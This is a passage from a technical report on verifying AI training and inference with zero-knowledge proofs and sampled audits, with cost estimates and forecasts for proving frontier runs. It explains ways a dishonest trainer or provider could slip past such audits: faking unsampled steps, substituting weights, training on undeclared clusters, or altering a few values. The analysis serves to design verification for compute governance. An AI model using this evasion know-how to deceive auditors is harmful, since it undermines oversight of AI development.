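In FlashProve's timings, the commitment's share of the total time depends heavily on batch size. If the weights changed after every batch of 24,576 tokens, the 39-minute commitment would take ten times as long as the 223-second proof. For a batch of 16 million tokens, the forward pass alone would take about 40 hours to prove on the same GPU, and the commitment would be less than 2% of the total.

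A similar calculation is possible for a dense model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Llama 3.1 405B. With 16 million tokens per step, the new weights add

405 × 10⁹ ÷ (16 × 10⁶) ≈ 25,000

committed values per token. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers that are 16,384 numbers wide. If Sable's witness grew in proportion to both, the forward pass would need about 106 million committed values per token for sequences of 2,048 tokens.

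The optimizer adds more committed values. The table assumes that the prover commits to ten values for each weight: the new weight, the two averages, and seven others for the gradient, the square root, the division and the rounding. It shows the update's share of all committed values, counting only the forward pass and the update.

| Tokens per step | New weights only | Ten values per weight |
|---|---|---|
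| 2,048 (one sequence) | 65% | 95% |
| 131,072 (64 sequences) | 3% | 23% |
| 16 million | 0.02% | 0.2% |

Including the backward pass would lower these shares further. At Solberg's estimate of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds per value, committing to the new weights would take 93 seconds on one H100, and committing to ten values per weight would take about 16 minutes. The change in weights is therefore a serious problem when proving one short sequence but negligible when proving a pretraining step.

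This assumes that the prover can treat the batch as a whole, even though a batch of 16 million tokens is far too large for one machine. This is possible because gradients add up across tokens. In the 2 by 2 example, the first token contributes the rows (2, 0) and (1, 0) to the weight gradient, and the second contributes (0, 6) and (0, 8). Their sum is the full gradient, with rows (2, 6) and (1, 8). Each machine can prove its own tokens' contribution at the same random point, and the results have to add up to the value of the committed total at that point. The prover then needn't commit to a separate 405-billion-entry gradient for every machine. VeriDP can't use this shortcut, because it has to limit the size of each sample's gradient before adding it to the total.

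A sum of 16 million products of 8-bit integers can be about 120 times Sable's prime, so these sums would need a larger field, such as FlashProve's 64-bit one.

Storage is a more practical difficulty if the trainer wants to make proofs later. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang calculate that a 405-billion-parameter model takes up 810 GB at 16 bits per weight, so keeping the weights from 100 steps takes 81 TB. Storing AdamW's two averages for each weight, at 4 bytes each, would add 3.2 TB per step unless the trainer recomputed them from an earlier checkpoint.

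### Floating point

These estimates don't account for the difference between provers, which work with integers or fixed-point numbers, and training, which runs in floating point. As in inference, the order of floating-point additions affects the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice leaves 1,000, but adding 4 and 4 first gives 1,010. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this mismatch acceptable for inference but not for training, where the aim is to prove the operations that the GPUs performed. Training in fixed-point numbers could change the result. VFT keeps 14 binary digits after the point by default, so its smallest step is about 0.00006, and it would round a weight change of 0.00002 to zero. Akgül and colleagues say that larger models may need 20 digits to keep AdamW stable. Even with adapters of rank 8, their fixed-point version had 2.2% higher perplexity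 than ordinary fine-tuning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving the floating-point operations, using special circuits for the number formats that GPUs use. The GPUs would then have to add numbers in a fixed order, which slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%.

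## Can proofs of a random sample replace a proof of the whole run?

Proving every step of a frontier training run would take many times as much computing as the run itself. An auditor could instead have the trainer commit to every step and then prove only a few steps, picked at random. If a share s of the steps is false and the auditor checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false step is

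1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If 3% of the steps are false, 100 checks miss all of them with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditor catches the trainer about 95% of the time.

| Share of false steps | Chance of detection with 100 checks | With 1,000 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95% | over 99.99% | 99 |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.99% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 2,995 |
| one in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 3 million |

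If a trainer falsified a fraction s of the steps, an auditor needs about 3/s random checks for a 95% chance of catching at least one false step, however long the run is. About 300 checks are enough if 1% of the steps are false, but they would almost always miss a single false step in a million.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two earlier systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that prove randomly selected training iterations.

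### Committing before the choice

The trainer has to commit to all the steps before learning which ones the auditor will check. A trainer who knew that the auditor would check only steps 12 and 70 out of 100 could carry out those two correctly and fake the other 98.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore have the auditor commit to a random seed before training starts. The trainer publishes a hash for each step, and each hash also covers the one before it, so nobody can change an early step without changing every later hash. When training ends, the auditor signs the last hash and only then reveals the seed, which determines the steps to check.

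If the trainer can't produce a proof for a sampled step, the auditor has to count it as a failure. Otherwise a trainer could claim to have lost the files whenever the auditor picked a false step. But this means an honest trainer has to be able to prove any step the auditor might pick. Storing the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model from 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes. The trainer could instead store occasional checkpoints and recompute the steps between them, or the auditor could check the run in short stretches, using a new random seed to pick the steps in each.

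### Sampling a provider's replies

Sampling can make even a very high overhead tolerable for inference. Suppose a provider handles a billion tokens per day and uses an extra 0.1% of computing for proofs. If proving a token takes a million times as much work as processing it, the provider can prove one token per day. If 3% of the tokens were false, these daily checks would have a 95% chance of exposing the provider within about 100 days.

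But a token's proof also has to cover the tokens before it. With 10,000 of them, the same budget would allow only one check every 27 years.

Newer provers make sampling practical again. At FlashProve's overhead factor of 94, the budget would cover about ten windows of 1,024 tokens per day, so 100 checks would take ten days. Each check would still cover only one generated token. Proving the whole reply helps most when few of its tokens are false. If a 1,000-token reply contains one false token, a proof of the whole reply will expose it, while a check of one random token has a 0.1% chance of finding it. If the entire reply is false, checking any one token is usually enough.

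### A design for sampling a training run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues apply sampling to the pretraining of large dense models. Their design has five stages:

1. **Commitment.** The trainer publishes a hash that fixes the dataset, the initial weights and a private specification of the training procedure. The specification includes the layers, the number formats, the order of additions and the seed for shuffling the data. The auditor then picks random examples from the dataset, and the trainer proves one full training step on them.
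2. **Hashing during training.** At every step, the GPUs hash six sets of values per layer: the layer's input and output, the queries, keys and values, and the output of attention.
3. **Network taps.** Devices on the links between servers hash the traffic independently. Without them, a trainer could invent consistent hashes for a run that never took place. The auditor would ideally own these devices, but early versions could use network cards that sign their own reports.
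4. **Challenge.** The auditor picks a step, a part of the model and random entries to check. The trainer loads the stored weights and runs that part again to recover the values.
5. **Proof.** A zkVM, a prover for ordinary programs, checks that the recovered values match the hashes and that the selected calculations are correct.

In the earlier 2 by 2 matrix example, the auditor might pick the bottom right entry of the product. The trainer would give the zkVM the row (3, 4), the column (5, 3) and the result 27. The zkVM would check that all three belong to the committed matrices and that 3 · 5 + 4 · 3 = 27. If the trainer had sent the result to another server, the zkVM would also look for 27 in the tap's record. The auditor would see only the proof, not the numbers.

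The design checks individual entries because the shortcuts for checking whole matrix products fail with floating-point numbers. The two sides of Freivalds' check would round differently, so the check would reject even a correct product. Checking every multiplication is far too slow. The zkVM needs about 90 constraints for each multiply-add, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that 1,024 GPUs can prove a billion constraints per second. At that speed, proving one training step of a 405-billion-parameter model on just 2,048 tokens would take about seven years.

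They therefore check 4,605 random entries of most matrix products. If at least 1% of a product's entries are false, the chance of missing all of them is about 10⁻²⁰.

Other proposals use sampling without relying on zero-knowledge proofs. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the verifier also receives only signed hashes and later challenges a random subset of the records. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes evaluating such samples on computers cut off from outside networks, and lists zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B" for when they mature.

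### What the design would cost

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training. The estimate covers the trainer's extra work during the run but not the proofs. The table uses their example of a $100 million run.

| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making GPU results exactly repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million | measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s |
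| Hashing during training | $0.5–1.5 million | estimated for an optimized program |
| A mix of mostly small challenges | $0.33 million | estimated |
| 500 to 1,000 challenges of full steps | $7–14 million | estimated |

The overhead of making results repeatable rises with sequence length, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 8.2% at 8,192, so longer sequences could push the total overhead above 10%. The measurements also exclude a common way of training large models, in which the GPUs in a server share each matrix product. The settings that make the resulting communication repeatable reduce its bandwidth by at least 64%, and the proposed replacement doesn't exist yet. The paper's hashing program slows training by 1.6% to 3.3%, about two to three times the paper's estimate for an optimized one.

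The cheap mix of challenges consists of 10,000 checks of single operations, 500 of half a layer, 100 of six layers in a row and 10 of full steps. If 1% of the steps were false, the ten full-step checks would miss all of them about 90% of the time. With 1,000 full-step checks, that chance would fall to about 0.004%, but the proofs would cost $14 million. The smaller checks help most when a false step affects many operations.

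Even that may be far too low, because the estimate of $14,000 per full step is for 2,048 tokens, while the pretraining step in the previous section had 16 million. Each entry of a weight gradient is a sum of contributions from every token, so checking the same number of entries for the full batch would take about 220 times as much work and cost roughly $3 million per step. 500 such checks would cost more than ten times as much as the training run. The auditor could check a random part of each batch instead, but would then miss errors in the other parts.

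Much of this computing time comes from floating-point arithmetic. A sampled check of one step on 2,048 tokens is estimated to take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs. At Sable's speed per parameter, an exact integer proof of the forward pass alone would take about ten minutes on one GPU. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that training in 8-bit integers would make Freivalds' check usable, but that no frontier model does all its pretraining that way.

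Nobody has built the complete system. Its proving speed and the 90 constraints per multiply-add are estimates, and the true number of constraints could be from 50 to 150. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues forecast a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months. They see the greatest risk in proving the backward pass in floating point, which nobody has done even for a transformer with a million parameters.

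### Proving a result instead of the training

*zkLLMPoT* proves how well the finished model performs instead of proving the training steps. The trainer commits to the final weights, the auditor then chooses test sequences, and the trainer proves the model's score on them, such as its average prediction error. Because the commitment comes first, the trainer cannot adjust the model to suit the test. The amount of work needed for the proof does not depend on the number of training steps.

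A company that claimed to have fine-tuned a model on medical text could use this method to prove that the model has a low prediction error on new medical text. The paper cites earlier work in which such fine-tuning reduced the error from 1.32 to 0.99. Auditors could also test whether a model does equally well on two groups' data, or whether it has memorized a particular document.

The paper's proving time of 131 seconds, for a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, is a sum of benchmarks for separate operations on synthetic numbers. Some of the times are interpolated. Committing to the weights would take roughly another half hour, once per model. If every sequence took 131 seconds, proving a test with 1,000 sequences would take about 36 hours on one GPU.

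The proof shows how well the model does on the test but not how the trainer produced the model. A trainer could exceed a compute limit or use forbidden data and still pass. The sampling formula also applies to the test questions. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, 1,000 random prompts have a 0.1% chance of including one that triggers the misbehavior.

### Checking one path through a reply

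*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* applies sampling within a single inference. The provider commits to the model's internal values. The client then picks an output value at random and checks that it follows from the weights and values that feed into it. Next, the client picks one of those earlier values at random and repeats the check, working back until it reaches the input.

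This works because a different model usually produces different internal values along most paths. The researchers compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version on 25 sequences and found measurable differences in every block of layers. They also tried to forge internal values that would pass the test, but none came close over about 3.5 million paths.

The method takes very little computing. Committing to the values for 64 positions takes 5.8 milliseconds, and checking a proof takes about 12 milliseconds. zkLLM's 388 seconds is for a longer input, but the difference is still several thousandfold after scaling for length. The proof is about 3.4 MB and reveals some of the model's weights.

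The path test is much weaker against a provider that changes only a few values. If a layer has 4,096 values and the provider alters one, a random path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through it. Checking 100 paths would find the change about 2% of the time. A 95% chance of finding it would take about 12,300 paths, or roughly 42 GB of proofs at 3.4 MB each. The researchers leave security against arbitrary cheating with language models as an open problem. Their method is best suited to catching providers that regularly swap in another model, especially if the penalty for being caught is large.

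### A single false step

In training, one false step can change the whole model. A trainer could replace the weights at step 50,000 with ones from an undeclared run and compute every other step correctly. An auditor who checked 1,000 of the run's 100,000 steps at random would have a 1% chance of catching the false one, and would have to check 95,000 to have a 95% chance. If the trainer instead added poisoned text to ten steps, an auditor who checked 1,000 would have about a 10% chance of catching at least one of them.

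An auditor who picks the step containing an error may still miss it, because the auditor checks only some of the step's entries. In the 405-billion-parameter model, a layer's output for 2,048 tokens has about 34 million entries. If only one is false, 4,605 random checks have about a 0.01% chance of finding it.

Honest runs also contain errors, because GPUs occasionally produce a wrong result without reporting a fault. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of this size. If an honest trainer reran an affected step, the result would not match the committed hash, and the trainer could fail the check. If auditors excused such failures, a dishonest trainer could blame false steps on hardware.

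### Computation outside the record

Sampling is better at catching large violations within the recorded run. If a trainer used twice as much data as declared, about half of the steps would contain undeclared examples, and seven random checks would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of those steps. The same chance would take two checks if the trainer used ten times as much data as declared, and 49 if it used 10% more. The network taps would reveal extra steps without any proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a declared limit on training compute would therefore cost only $15,000 to $25,000.

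That estimate doesn't cover training on a cluster without taps. A trainer could train a model there and present the result as the initial weights of the declared run. The design proves that training started from the committed weights, but not that those weights were random. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave proving the origin of the initial weights to a later extension. The taps also capture only traffic between servers, not between the GPUs inside one.

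Finding undeclared work requires evidence of what the hardware was doing, which a proof about the declared work cannot provide. *notes on software based compute usage verification* explores "memory exhaustion protocols", in which a verifier interacts with the prover to decide whether to report it for breaking a treaty on compute use. Such protocols would address undeclared work, which sampled proofs do not cover.

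### From correct steps to a correct run

Correct steps form one run only if each starts from the weights the previous one produced. Comparing hashes can confirm this for every step, but it doesn't show that the steps outside the sample were calculated correctly.

Sable also opens only 153 random positions, but its proof covers the entire computation because its encoding spreads any change over more than half of the positions and its sumchecks and lookups connect all the values. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite the PCP theorem from complexity theory, which shows that proofs can be rewritten so that a few random checks expose any error. A training record hashed step by step does not have this property, because one step can be false while all the others are correct.

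For this reason, they distinguish between proving the sampled steps and proving the whole run. One of their planned extensions would prove the whole run with an incremental proof, updated after every step. The trainer would then have to prove every step, which sampling was meant to avoid.

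## When could a frontier training run be proved?

At the proving speeds of late 2026, proving every step of the training run for Llama 3.1 405B would take about 300,000 GPU-years, 86 times the GPU time of the run itself, and cost about $6.6 billion. Nobody has built a prover for such a run, so these figures are extrapolated from measurements of inference proofs.

### Published forecasts

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit judged in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that proofs could not efficiently handle "long sequences of gradient updates on billion-parameter models". Two years later, Baker, Kulp and colleagues estimated the overhead of proving training at about 500,000 times and warned that a proof would reveal the model's architecture. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite both judgements and accept them for the provers that existed then. The 500,000 figure now looks far too high, since even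 zkLLM's 2024 speed implies a factor of about 5,000 by the method used below.

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues forecast a working system by about mid-2029. It would prove only random samples of a dense model's pretraining. They list thirteen open problems and say the date depends on coordinated progress. Three of the problems are critical: making the backward pass of attention exactly repeatable without slowing it much, matching network traffic to the numbers it carries, and proving a backward pass in floating point.

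Other forecasts put inference before training. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, says real-time proofs of frontier inference are increasingly plausible in the coming years, but lists training as a direction for future research. The AI 2040 plan proposes first verifying that monitored computers run only permitted models, and verifying training later. Lui (2026) writes in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* that verifying training is arguably more demanding but would allow some training to continue. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes as a non-expert in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centers.

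### An estimate for Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Sable proves inference in about 0.5 picoseconds per parameter and token, and training takes about three times as much work as a forward pass. The proof would therefore take

405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² × 3 × 0.5 × 10⁻¹² s ≈ 9.5 × 10¹² s

of GPU time. That is 2.6 billion GPU-hours, or $6.6 billion at $2.50 each. The 16,384 H100s that trained the model would need 18 years to finish the proof. Different GPUs can prove different steps at the same time, so 300,000 GPUs could do it in a year.

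The 6ND count gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for training, which matches the published total for the run. If the GPUs ran at 35% of their peak of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the run took 30 million GPU-hours and cost $76 million at the same price. That is within the range of $60 million to $120 million that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give for runs of this kind.

The factor of 86 depends on several assumptions. The table changes one at a time.

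| Change to the estimate | Proving time relative to the run |
|---|---|
| None | 86 |
| Sequences of 16,384 tokens instead of 4,096 | 130 |
| Hidden weights, at FlashProve's speed | 97 |
| Training in 8-bit formats, at twice the speed | 170 |
| Fewer committed values per parameter, because the model is wider | 43 |
| Mixture of experts, at FlashProve's speed | 97 |
| Mixture of experts, at Sable's speed | 580–1,060 |

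The figure of 43 comes from scaling Sable's witness to Llama's layers and width. This gives about half as many committed values per parameter as in Qwen2.5-32B. FlashProve's speed is for contexts of 1,024 tokens, so the figures in both of its rows are probably too low for training on longer sequences.

The estimate also assumes that the model can be trained with integer arithmetic without losing quality, and that the backward pass takes at most twice as long to prove as the forward pass, even though sums over a large batch need a larger field than Sable's. It leaves out merging the proofs of the individual steps, which should add little.

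For a mixture-of-experts model, the choice of prover matters as much as model size. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion per token. At FlashProve's speed, fully proving a training run for a model of that size on 15.6 trillion tokens would take about 27,000 GPU-years and cost $0.6 billion. At the speed Sable reached when proving one sequence through its mixture-of-experts model, it would take almost 300,000 GPU-years, about the same as for Llama 3.1 405B.

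### Larger runs

Proving a training step takes 1.5 picoseconds per parameter per token, and running it takes about 0.017. Proving therefore takes 86 times as long as running, regardless of the number of parameters and tokens. The table applies the same assumptions to dense runs of four sizes. The largest is an assumed size for a large run in 2026.

| Run | Operations | Cost of training | GPU-years to prove | Cost of the proof |
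|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk | 10²⁵ | $20 million | 79,000 | $1.7 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $76 million | 300,000 | $6.6 billion |
| At the threshold in a US order revoked in 2025 | 10²⁶ | $200 million | 790,000 | $17 billion |
| Assumed large 2026 run | 10²⁷ | $2 billion | 7.9 million | $174 billion |

If a developer with a fixed budget had to prove every step, it could therefore afford a training run only about 1/87 as large as it could without proofs. A larger budget would not change that fraction, but a lower ratio of proving cost to training cost would. At a ratio of 1, the developer could afford a run half as large.

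The absolute cost matters more for a rule with a fixed threshold. A run of 10²⁵ operations stays the same size while provers and GPUs improve, so proving one will eventually become affordable, even if proving the largest runs remains too expensive.

### How far the trend can carry

Proving time halved every five to six months between zkLLM in April 2024 and Sable in November 2026, but that rate is too fast for forecasting the ratio. It compares systems that prove different statements, and part of the gain came from a newer GPU, which would speed up training too. Excluding the hardware gain, proving became 13 to 21 times faster over those 31 months, so proving time halved every seven to eight months. At that rate, the ratio would fall from 86 to 10 around the end of 2028 and to 1 between mid-2030 and mid-2031. If the starting ratio is wrong by a factor of two, these dates move by seven or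 eight months.

A prover like Sable reruns the model to rebuild its witness, so the ratio could not fall much below 1. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that verification must add less than 10% to the cost of training to be economically rational. A full proof with such a prover would exceed that limit even if the trend continued, but a proof of only a sample of the computation could stay within it.

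The trend may also slow well before the ratio reaches 1. Solberg's cost model suggests that better code could make Sable about 1.7 times as fast on batches of sequences. Together with the saving from Llama's greater width, this would lower the ratio to about 25. To reach 6, provers would also have to halve both the number of committed values and the time for each. All the improvements known today would therefore lower the ratio by a factor of about 14, and getting from 6 to 1 would take new ideas.

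Custom chips could lower the ratio further. If a chip sped up the whole prover fivefold for the same money, as the PipeSC design does for sumcheck alone, the ratio would fall from 25 to 5, or from 6 to about 1. That speedup is optimistic, because memory bandwidth already limits some of the work.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom chips for verifying the training hardware to take six to ten years, and inspectors would have to certify those chips. A chip that only makes proofs wouldn't need certification, because a false result would fail the verifier's check. If a company started designing one in 2027 and took four years, the chip would be ready around 2031. The company would also have to settle on a proof system before then.

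| Scenario | Ratio to the run | Cost for Llama 3.1 405B | Possible date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 10 | $0.8 billion | around the end of 2028 |
| Trend continues further | 1 | $76 million | mid-2030 to mid-2031 |
| Progress stops at better code for present methods | 25 | $1.9 billion | 2027 |
| New protocols halve the values and the time for each | 6 | $0.5 billion | depends on research |
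| Custom chips with present methods | 5 | $0.4 billion | around 2031 |
| Custom chips with the new protocols | about 1 | $0.1 billion | 2031 or later |

All of these costs, including those for custom chips, are based on today's price of $2.50 per GPU-hour. A slowdown factor between 6 and 25 seems most likely over the next few years, because it requires only improvements that Solberg's measurements already suggest. A full proof of a frontier run would then be technically possible but would cost several times as much as the run, and few developers would pay that voluntarily.

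### Proving a sample of integer steps

Proving a sample of the steps would already be affordable if the run used integers. At 0.5 picoseconds, proving one complete step of 16 million tokens would take about 2,700 GPU-hours and cost $6,750. Five percent of the training budget would pay for proofs of about 560 of the run's roughly 975,000 steps. If 1% of the steps were false, the auditor would have a better than 99% chance of finding one.

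The floating-point design described earlier would cost roughly $3 million for a step of that size and check only some of its entries. The number format therefore changes the cost by a factor of more than 400, far more than five years of the assumed chip development would. Training a frontier model in integers might make verification practical sooner than faster proofs would, if developers could do it without making the model worse.

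### Floating point

Developers are unlikely to change their number format just to make proofs faster, so researchers are also looking for faster ways to prove floating-point training. One option is to convert the floating-point numbers to exact integers. These would be too long for a 31-bit field, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that splitting them up would make each operation take about 121 times as much computation. The prover would still have to show that the GPU rounded the exact result correctly.

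Another option is a version of sumcheck that tolerates small errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a shortcut of this kind could cut the largest part of the proving computation by a factor of 10 to 100. The tolerance is hard to set. If a check accepts any sum within 0.01 of the exact one, a dishonest trainer can shift each sum up or down by 0.009. Over a million steps, these shifts might change the model.

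Song provides some evidence that tolerances can work for inference. In tests on five models running in their ordinary number formats, the checks wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of matrix products. This result is still consistent with a false rejection rate of about one in 600,000 blocks. A training run has far more blocks than that, so an honest trainer could face many false alarms. The tests also did not include a backward pass.

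Nvidia, AMD and Intel processors add numbers in different orders and round differently, so a floating-point prover currently needs a hand-built circuit for each type of chip. Making training exactly repeatable also slows it. The backward pass of attention takes 23% to 82% longer in its exactly repeatable mode, and the target is a slowdown of under 5%.

### Other kinds of training run

Mixture-of-experts models make sampled proofs harder because the trainer would have to commit to the router's choices at every step and prove them correct. Those choices also determine which data travels between servers, so the traffic at a network tap cannot be predicted. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have not yet worked out what such proofs would cost.

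In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and then trains on them according to how well they score. The proof has to cover both the random numbers used to generate the answers and the scoring. If another model does the scoring, that model needs its own training record. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and code, where a fixed program can score the answers.

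Reinforcement learning may have a lower overhead factor than pretraining, because generating answers takes longer than training on them but doesn't take longer to prove. By Solberg's timings for Qwen2.5-32B, generating a token takes about 1.8 milliseconds of GPU time in a full batch, and training on it takes about 0.34 milliseconds if training runs as efficiently as prefill. Proving both would take about 62 milliseconds, or some 28 times as long as running them. Training alone would take about 140 times as long to prove as to run on the same GPU. These figures leave out scoring the answers, which could be slow to prove if it involves running long programs.

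Some developers also spread a run over several data centers. The mathematics of a full proof stays the same, since the fingerprints of the weights have to match wherever each step ran. In a sampled design, however, different companies or countries may control different network links, so the auditor has to combine records from taps with different clocks and owners.

Finally, someone has to translate the developer's training code into the form the prover uses. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose an automatic converter that stops when it reaches an operation it doesn't support. A mistake in the converter would make an honest trainer's proof fail but not let a dishonest trainer's proof pass.

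### Provers written by AI

AI systems could speed up much of this work. *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026) reports that Claude did most of the work on FlashProve, including code, papers, testing and review. Lean proofs make up 95.2% of the published repository, at nearly 400 MB, and the release includes a 114-page paper on the protocol.

AI agents can try many proof system designs with little human help, because a program can measure proving time exactly and Lean can check a security argument. Better code for existing methods would speed up proving by less than a factor of two, though, so AI would have to find new protocols to change the forecast much. The agents could also make training code faster, which would raise the ratio again.

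Mistakes are another limit, because measuring speed doesn't reveal flaws like the one in zkLLM's published code. Even with Lean, people have to confirm that the theorem describes the training run they care about. For a run that uses mixture of experts, reinforcement learning and several data centers, stating that theorem correctly could take longer than making the prover fast.
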